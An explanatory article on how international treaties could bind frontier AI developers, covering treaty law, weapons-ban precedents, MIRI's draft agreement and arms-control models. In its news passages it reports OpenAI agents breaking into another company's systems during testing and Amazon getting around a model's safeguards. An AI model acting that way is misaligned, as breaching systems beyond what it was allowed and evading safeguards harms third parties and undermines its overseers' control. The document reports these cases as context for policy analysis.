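# International treaty designs for binding frontier AI developers

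## Treaties, states and the companies that build frontier AI

An international treaty on frontier AI would be a legally binding agreement between states to limit, or at least supervise, the development of the most capable AI systems. No such treaty exists yet, but researchers, campaigners and some politicians have proposed several, usually drawing on agreements about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or on the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These older agreements are awkward models because frontier AI is built by private companies, which cannot sign treaties. Governments would have to use an agreement between states to limit what those companies do.

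### What frontier AI is, and what it takes to build

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that counted in 2023 does not count now. A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains such systems. Superintelligence, which many treaty proposals mention, means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Politicians use the word more loosely. After US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two had agreed on "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A ban on "super intelligence" would cover all AI in that sense, but only AI substantially better than humans in the stricter sense.

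The core of a frontier system is a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns an input into an output. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers. They mostly have it predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and afterwards reward it for good answers and finished tasks. Training requires chips, data, algorithms and staff, and produces a file that is easy to copy.

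Treaty drafters pay most attention to chips, because they are costly physical objects that inspectors can count. The usual yardstick is the H100, a processor made by the American company Nvidia. Scher (2025) pointed out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that an H100 draws about as much power as an average home. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt the race towards superintelligence. He also guessed, calling the estimate speculative, that about three factories make the central component of nearly all such chips. That concentration may be easing. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, claimed to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors.

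Compute is the calculation that chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single elementary piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is a legal limit based on the number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* covers systems trained with at least 10²³ FLOP (a one with 23 zeros), which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), though it marks the Grok 4 estimate as speculative.

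More compute does not reliably produce a better model. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a 120th of the estimate for Grok 4. It appeared four months later and scored 145 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, against 147 for Grok 4. Better training algorithms presumably account for part of this, since they get more out of the same chips. Scher argued for restricting compute and research together, because if a treaty stopped only one, progress would continue through the other.

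Developers get data from the public internet, licensed collections and, increasingly, other models. Their staff are harder to study from outside. Epoch AI reviewed more than 1,600 job postings at six Chinese developers to find out what those companies were short of and what they hoped to build.

A developer spends less than half of its compute on the big training run that a threshold would catch. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, the running of finished models for customers. By an earlier estimate, most of its research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

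### Who builds it, and where

Five American developers used the most compute among those Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Home state | Estimated compute in use, December 2025, in H100 equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) |
| Google DeepMind | United States, with a base in the United Kingdom | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) |
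| Anthropic | United States | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) |

These figures are already old because the industry is growing so fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The figures also don't show who owns the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, so an inspector visiting a data centre may well be dealing with its owner rather than the AI developer.

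In China the best-known developers are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and Tencent and Meituan now have competitive models too. Many of them publish their weights, so anyone can download and run the models. How far they trail American developers is in dispute. Epoch AI's index shows Chinese models an average of seven months behind between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In July 2026 Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Trump claimed in September that the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Epoch AI's measured estimate deserves more weight than Trump's claim, but it doesn't cover Moonshot's release.

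Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, though other countries also have developers, such as Mistral in France. A treaty that either of the two stayed out of would leave much of frontier AI development uncovered. The Associated Press made the same point in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026). In that article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement between the two "may be near impossible" for now and hoped only that both leaders would acknowledge the risks.

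### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Most of the rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties by the United Nations' count. The United States and India are not parties, but Wikipedia's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lists both as accepting parts of the convention as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states treat them as law in practice.

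Suppose the United States, China and a dozen other countries negotiate a treaty to cap training compute. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can act for their states automatically, while other delegates normally carry a document of authority known as full powers. The states that drew up the text adopt it by unanimous consent or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote unless they choose another rule, and then they sign it.

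Signing a treaty usually does not by itself bind a state to the terms. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A signatory that rushed through a giant training run before the treaty's cap on training took effect could plausibly be accused of breaching this duty.

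Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound. It often follows a vote at home (an American president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate), and a state usually completes it by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. States that missed the signing can often join later, by accession. The treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, once the conditions written into it are met. A state that has consented is called a state party once the treaty is in force for it. It must then perform the treaty in good faith, and how it may leave depends largely on the treaty's exit clause.

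A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies a provision for itself, unless the treaty prohibits this or the reservation would contradict the treaty's purpose. Reservations are reciprocal, so if the United States exempted its military laboratories from the compute cap and China accepted the reservation, China's military laboratories would also be exempt in its dealings with the United States. To rule out such exemptions, drafters have to prohibit reservations in the text.

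The rule of treaty law that matters most for AI is Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that never joined (a "third state") unless that state consents. The commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* grounds the rule in the sovereignty and independence of states. A third state can still be bound if it expressly accepts an obligation in writing or if the treaty's rule becomes customary law. Neither route is much use at the start, and a custom of limiting compute cannot exist before states have practised it. As far as the treaty is concerned, a developer whose government has not joined may lawfully exceed the compute cap.

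Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty binds each of them in respect of its entire territory. If the United States were a party, it would be unclear whether this default covered an American company that trains a model in a rented data centre in a non-party state. A careful text would explicitly cover the company's activities abroad.

### Why a company is not a party

The Vienna Convention applies to treaties between states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) was written to cover treaties with bodies such as the United Nations, but it is not in force. Neither convention provides for companies as parties, and a developer such as OpenAI cannot ratify a treaty.

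SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an AI accord with the Trump administration, and in December 2026 they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is not a treaty, because the United States is the only state that signed it, and it gives China or France no legal claim if Google breaks it.

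A treaty normally affects a company in two steps. The state takes on a duty to other states, then makes the company comply. A minority of treaties put duties on companies or individuals directly. Countries differ on what the second step requires. In the United Kingdom, a treaty doesn't change domestic law until Parliament legislates. In the United States, some treaties, called self-executing, operate as federal law once ratified, while others have no effect in the courts until Congress passes a statute.

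A treaty's wording often determines whether it can work as law by itself or needs national legislation. "Each party shall take measures to prevent training above the threshold" is addressed to governments and plainly calls for legislation. "No person shall train a model above the threshold" could work as law by itself, but legislation is generally still needed to set the fine, choose a regulator and give its staff the right to enter a data centre.

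Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not invoke its internal law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. If the president ratified the compute cap with the Senate's approval but Congress never passed the implementing bill, and a company then trained a model above the cap, the United States would be in breach of its obligation to China even though the company had broken no law.

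### Warheads belong to governments, models to firms

In nuclear arms control, the governments that signed treaties usually built and owned the weapons they had to dismantle. Scher named private ownership as a key difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, drew the same contrast from an earlier article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, and added that competing companies may undervalue national interests. They also cited that article's points that nuclear weapons are physical and need heavy infrastructure, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, and that AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate.

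The claim about small laboratories no longer fits frontier AI. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was drawing 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes and too much to hide in a small laboratory. The claim is more accurate for models that arrive some months behind the frontier using far less compute, and for copies of weights that are already public.

Another difference is that companies sell the models a treaty would limit, and OpenAI's products serve around a billion people. Scher compared the market for ozone-damaging chemicals at the time of the Montreal Protocol, around $10 billion, with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia's shares in 2025. The ratio means little because it compares a year's sales with a stock market valuation, but the affected industry is certainly much bigger this time. The Montreal Protocol is still a useful corrective to the nuclear comparison, because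 states used it to limit chemicals that private firms made.

Governments can also restrict privately owned models. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, including its own employees, and the government lifted the controls two weeks later (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). But the government showed no wish to make this power permanent. An executive order from the same month invited companies to submit models for testing before release, and expressly ruled out reading it as a basis for mandatory licensing.

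In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during testing. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that incidents of this kind increased demand for binding rules. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but it places no limits on anyone. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

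### What a drafter has to settle

Anyone who drafts a treaty for frontier AI has four questions to settle, whichever older agreement serves as the model.

A treaty could prohibit training above some number of FLOP, certain research, or only the release of a dangerous model. A ban only on release would let a developer use the model internally. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation already has this gap.

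A frontier AI treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it also has to cover the firms that train the models, the firms that own the chips, and any laboratories that governments run themselves.

To verify compliance with an AI treaty, governments could vouch for their own companies, admit inspectors from an international body, or monitor one another with satellites and spies. Inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutron emissions to distinguish two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz found no comparable method for AI that could detect a harmful outcome in advance.

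A state that never consents to the treaty has no obligations under it, yet it may host a data centre or have citizens who have already downloaded a capable model. The parties can leave it alone, refuse to sell it chips, or go further and use the enforcement measures Scher lists, which range from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

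## Prohibition treaties, which ban an activity for everyone

In a prohibition treaty, every party accepts the same ban on an activity or object, with no exemption for powerful states or for states that already had the object when talks began. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is not a prohibition treaty in this sense, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the other parties promise never to acquire them.

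What a treaty forbids is separate from who has to join it, although the phrase "a ban for everyone" blurs the two. An absolute ban can bind nobody engaged in the banned activity, because none of the states involved has joined. Negotiators can also write the same ban to take effect only after particular states have ratified it.

### Four weapons bans

The best-known prohibition treaties forbid their parties similar things and differ much more in who joined.

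| Treaty | What every party gives up | Ratifications needed to start | Some of the states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons | 22, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union | Israel |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | The same for chemical weapons, and using them | 65, from any states | Israel, Egypt, North Korea |
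| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines | 40, from any states | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or TPNW (2017) | Developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons | 50, from any states | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins according to their purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but no party may hold germs or toxins of a type or in a quantity that peaceful work doesn't justify. Separating banned from permitted work would be similarly difficult for AI, since harmless and dangerous projects use the same chips and methods. The convention could not take effect until three leading military powers, including the Soviet Union, had ratified it, so they were bound from the start. But it provided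 for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union went on to run an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar purpose test and adds inspections, which extend to private chemical plants. States that owned chemical weapons accepted the same ban as other members and had to destroy their stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. This treaty comes closest of the four to what advocates of an AI ban want.

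The Mine Ban Treaty came about after negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision, produced only modest restrictions on mines in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban outside the convention, and the treaty opened for signature in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) took a similar route through the UN General Assembly. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text, while the nuclear-armed states did not take part. The United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they would never join and would reject any claim that the treaty was creating customary law. The TPNW lets a nuclear-armed state join after destroying its weapons, or join first and destroy them by a deadline, but no nuclear-armed state has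 joined.

Governments are having the same trouble with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rule book. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the result and pointed out that most countries supported work towards a treaty. Those countries could follow Canada's example and negotiate elsewhere, but the leading makers of the weapons would probably not join the treaty.

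A frontier AI treaty made this way would miss nearly every frontier developer, because the United States and China would probably stay out.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed AI ban drafted so far is designed to avoid that outcome by putting the United States and China in charge. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on the precedents for each. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which issued a shorter account, MIRI's *Summary*, in May 2026. That July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper under the same title in conference proceedings. The abstract still conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

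In Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and not to permit activities that "materially advance toward" it. The treaty includes the last promise because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology early. That protocol bans using and transferring such lasers, but states can still build and test them. Scher and colleagues wanted stronger wording, which would also prevent someone from creating superintelligence by accident.

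Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition. The article therefore adds a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the agreed limits is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would only have to prove that a company had done this, not that it intended to build superintelligence.

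Article IV prohibits training runs above a compute threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires approval for runs in a range below it. Article VIII restricts some research on general-purpose AI. A technical body would sort this research into work that governments monitor and work that nobody may conduct, fund, publish or teach. The restrictions also cover designing more efficient AI chips and improving how they are made. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal.

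Most of the other articles are about checking compliance. Under Articles V to VII, parties move all but small clusters of AI chips into declared sites, monitor the factories that make chips, and verify how the chips are being used. Article IX requires each government to have an agency that polices the research rules. Article X allows surprise inspections and offers asylum to whistleblowers, and Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the thresholds need changing.

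Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body. None of the four weapons bans has a similar governing body. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, who can only make recommendations. A French or Indian company that wanted to train a model in the supervised band would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre.

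The consensus rule also protects the two leading powers, the United States and China. A surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so either country could block one on its own territory. On the most natural reading, either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft's remedy is for each country to monitor the other with its own intelligence services, much as Washington and Moscow did under their nuclear arms agreements.

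An earlier version shared power more widely. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed an International Superintelligence Agency in which every party would have one vote. Its council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats. A majority could order an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could have blocked one alone. Scher and colleagues argue that the two-member council reflects who holds power over AI and makes the agreement easier to adapt, since fewer states have to approve each change. Abecassis, a co-author, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent shared threat.

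The MIRI draft is hard to classify. By the definition used here it is a prohibition treaty, since the United States and China accept the same ban as Fiji, but the states that hold the technology would run it. The ban would also have unequal effects, because companies could keep running models they had already trained. OpenAI could go on selling a model that a newcomer in India was no longer allowed to build. This partly resembles the NPT, but the United States would be giving up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks.

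The permission to keep running old models also depends on Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for their everyday use to speed up work on superintelligence. They warned that if models became that capable, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. That warning looks more pressing now, because the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 did so during testing, a stage that limits on training don't cover.

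### Action against states that stay out

The draft restricts non-parties as well as parties. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Article XI gives a party accused of cheating five days to explain itself, after which the council can call for sanctions. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group with a credible plan to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. After that, a party could sabotage the project by cyber attack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The parties agree not to retaliate against a justified action, and the council reviews each one.

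As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states carry out such attacks, but do not settle whether the attacks are legal. Parties to the treaty can agree not to object to strikes on their own data centres, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that never joined. The draft therefore relies on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. MIRI's practical argument is stronger. States that feared extinction would probably act anyway, and written conditions might make them act more carefully.

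Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, during that period, remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It could still be targeted after it leaves.

MIRI expects governments to adopt these measures in stages. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home. They then open secure communication channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits on training.

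Some events of 2026 look a little like the early steps, starting with the September agreement on a channel for AI incidents. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington would have to abandon that reasoning before it could sign anything like the MIRI draft.

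### An earlier draft, open to any two states

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence while working at the AI company Conjecture. Its cap is the same as MIRI's, but its ban is wider, covering the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the cap allows, so a party would have had to withdraw a product already on sale.

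The text also bans "human-level" AI, which it defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks without being confined to a narrow field. A strict government could argue that models on sale in 2026 already meet this definition.

Miotti's treaty follows the TPNW's approach to membership. It would be open to all states and would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so any two states could bring it into force. It names no leading powers and authorises no action against states that don't join. Parties would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and negotiate later over an agency to check compliance. These terms would make the treaty far easier to start than an agreement led by the United States and China, but it could operate for years without covering any frontier developer.

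The older draft is better in one respect, because it would let the future agency lift the moratorium if the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agreement in the MIRI paper has unlimited duration, and the paper covers possible conditions for lifting restrictions only in its discussion.

### Campaigns for a ban

Public campaigns have asked for something much less specific. In September 2025 a group of research organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Its announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent signatories, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates. The list later grew to more than 300 and includes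 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai is listed among the signatory organisations.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Examples include handing nuclear launch authority to AI, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing uncontrolled agents that can attack critical infrastructure. The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. That presumably helped it collect signatures, but it also means that a signatory may favour only a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches, which would not slow a frontier developer.

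The organisers named agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. If they meant the United Nations text on cloning, that example is weak, because in 2005 the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a more pointed statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the number of signatories later passed 100,000. Like MIRI's ban, this one applies to development, and it has two conditions for ending it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how to recognise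 superintelligence before someone builds it.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the red-lines campaign called for and are not close to one. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said international oversight was needed to keep humanity in control of the technology, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. His call asked states only to "begin discussions", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

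The nearest thing to a bloc of willing states appeared in September, when 22 political leaders endorsed A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They asked for mandatory testing and suggested exploring a UN institution that could set standards. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement isn't binding, and the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France did not sign it. Those are four of the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. The fifth, Russia, is not among the signatories the newspaper names.

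### The argument for a ban, premise by premise

Supporters of the drafts and campaigns, together with those who worked for the earlier weapons bans, supply the parts of a general argument for prohibition:

1. The danger is grave.
2. Nobody knows a safe level of the activity.
3. A single rule for everyone is clear.
4. A ban creates a stigma that spreads to states outside it.

From these it would follow that willing states should ban the activity now, without waiting for every powerful state to agree.

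The danger premise has the most support, though it rests on guesses about a technology that nobody has seen. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%, but Scher and colleagues reply that even 10% is far beyond what societies accept elsewhere, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. That is a good reason for drastic action, but a critic could accept it and still prefer strict licensing, under which a government lets companies train large models once they have shown they can do so safely. MIRI answers that regulators don't know how to make such systems safe either, so they would have no sound basis for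 granting a licence.

Both AI drafts permit training below a threshold, so their drafters evidently believe some level is safe. But they have no way to predict, before training, at what point above that level a model becomes dangerous. The safe level also falls over time. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given capability drops about threefold each year, and one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. A cap alone would therefore weaken every year, so Scher and colleagues added the research ban, a measure they call "controversial and normally a bad idea".

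Waiting until a model shows signs of danger before stopping, as opponents can propose, is a poor plan if the sign is the dangerous model itself, because people can already run or steal it by then. A more serious suggestion is to use AI to speed up safety research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but they doubt that early systems would be both trustworthy enough to rely on and capable enough to solve the problem.

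The comparison with older bans is weakest on clarity. A soldier can usually tell whether a device is designed to explode when a person steps on it, but a regulator cannot tell by looking at a model whether it could destroy humanity. The slogan "ban superintelligence" therefore has to be turned into thresholds, a list of approved training techniques, and exceptions for self-driving cars and medicine. The term is also ambiguous now that the White House calls all AI "super intelligence". Supporters can fairly respond that the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a simple prohibition with long technical annexes, and that Article II's presumption means inspectors don't have to argue about intentions. A ban also avoids negotiations over how much each state may keep. But the clear part of an AI ban would be the compute cap, which a treaty could include without banning superintelligence.

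Only the stigma premise explains how a treaty could matter without the powerful states. Parties outlaw the object and stop making, hosting and financing it. People come to see it as illegitimate, and governments outside the treaty then face opposition from allies, investors and their own public if they keep it. In 2014 the United States, which had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, adopted a policy of not using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump cancelled the policy in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A stigma that weakens when a state feels threatened would do little to restrain the United States and China in a race where each fears what the other might build.

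Superintelligence also has no visible victims, unlike mines and poison gas, and many people like the products of the companies that might build it.

Stigma may influence individual researchers more than governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and argue that most of them want to stay employed and within the law. Making dangerous AI research socially unacceptable could therefore have a large effect, even in a country that had not joined the treaty. Pachocki and Clinton signed the red-lines call, which suggests that some senior staff are open to the idea, but signing required little of them, and their employers have kept building more capable models.

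The larger difficulty is that if a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a stigma that deterred nineteen out of twenty developers would still fail. Campaigners against nuclear weapons can reasonably hope that opinion will shift over decades, but people who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot wait that long. This is presumably why MIRI relies on chip controls and the threat of force to deal with outsiders.

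### What a ban would miss, and what it would cost

The most common complaint about the TPNW is that it binds only states without nuclear weapons. An AI ban signed by Austria, Mexico and New Zealand would face the same complaint, and OpenAI and Alibaba would carry on as before. MIRI's own estimates support this. Scher and colleagues think that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

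Smaller states have more leverage over AI companies than over nuclear arsenals, however, because AI companies need customers. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in November 2026 that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, dpa-AFX reported. The September call's backers include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. If their governments refused to buy from any developer that trained above a cap, the developer would have to weigh those sales against the next model. That might change behaviour slightly. It would not stop a company whose government regarded the next model as a matter of national security, and that government might retaliate against the boycott.

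The other main objection is that a ban gives up large benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse through the monitoring of chips and researchers. On abuse, they reply that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. On benefits, they note that people could keep using today's models and developers could still build AI for specific purposes such as medicine. This answers only part of the objection, because much of the promise of frontier AI lies in general systems that can help with almost any research, and the agreement would freeze their development.

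The losses from a ban would depend mostly on how long it lasted. Scher and colleagues say a ban might last decades, and suggest lifting restrictions only after researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could accept decades of lost growth and slower medical progress to avoid it, but one that put the chance at 0.1% would probably refuse, however the treaty was worded.

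## Possessor-centred treaties, built around those who already have the technology

A possessor-centred treaty puts its main duties on the states that already have a capability, or has rules designed around them. One form is a mutual limit, in which the possessors cap what each of them may have, as the great naval powers did with battleships in 1922 and the United States and the Soviet Union later did with nuclear weapons. The other is a keep-and-renounce bargain, in which the possessors keep what they have and everyone else gives up the right to acquire it in return for benefits. The main example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In both forms, negotiators start with the states that could undermine the agreement by staying out.

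### Rivals who capped each other

| Treaty | Parties | Main limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and a maximum size for each ship | Expired in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | United States, Soviet Union | Two missile-defence sites each, cut to one in 1974 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
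| START I (1991) | United States, Soviet Union | 6,000 warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | United States, Russia | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

The naval treaty is the oldest of these and in some ways the most useful model for AI. After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued large shipbuilding programmes, which Britain had to try to match. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three countries stop building capital ships (in effect battleships) for ten years, scrap the unfinished ones and hold their fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6, with Japan's the smallest.

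Britain arguably had the strongest fleet in the world, but it accepted equality with the United States in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty because it expected to come third if the naval race continued. The treaty also left total cruiser tonnage uncapped, which suited Britain because it relied on cruisers to protect long sea routes. Japan's navy calculated that it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, but Japan settled for 60% after the United States and Britain agreed to build no new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American and Chinese negotiators might need a similar trade, in which one side accepts a worse ratio in exchange for a different kind of concession.

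The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. New ships could not exceed 35,000 tons. The parties had to make surplus ships unfit for combat within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen.

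An AI version could cap the size of each training run, as the treaty capped the size of each ship, and limit the total compute in each country. Epoch AI estimates that five American developers alone were using more than six million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The national limits would be the hard part to negotiate, because China would be unlikely to accept a ratio based on present stocks and the United States would be unlikely to accept equal limits.

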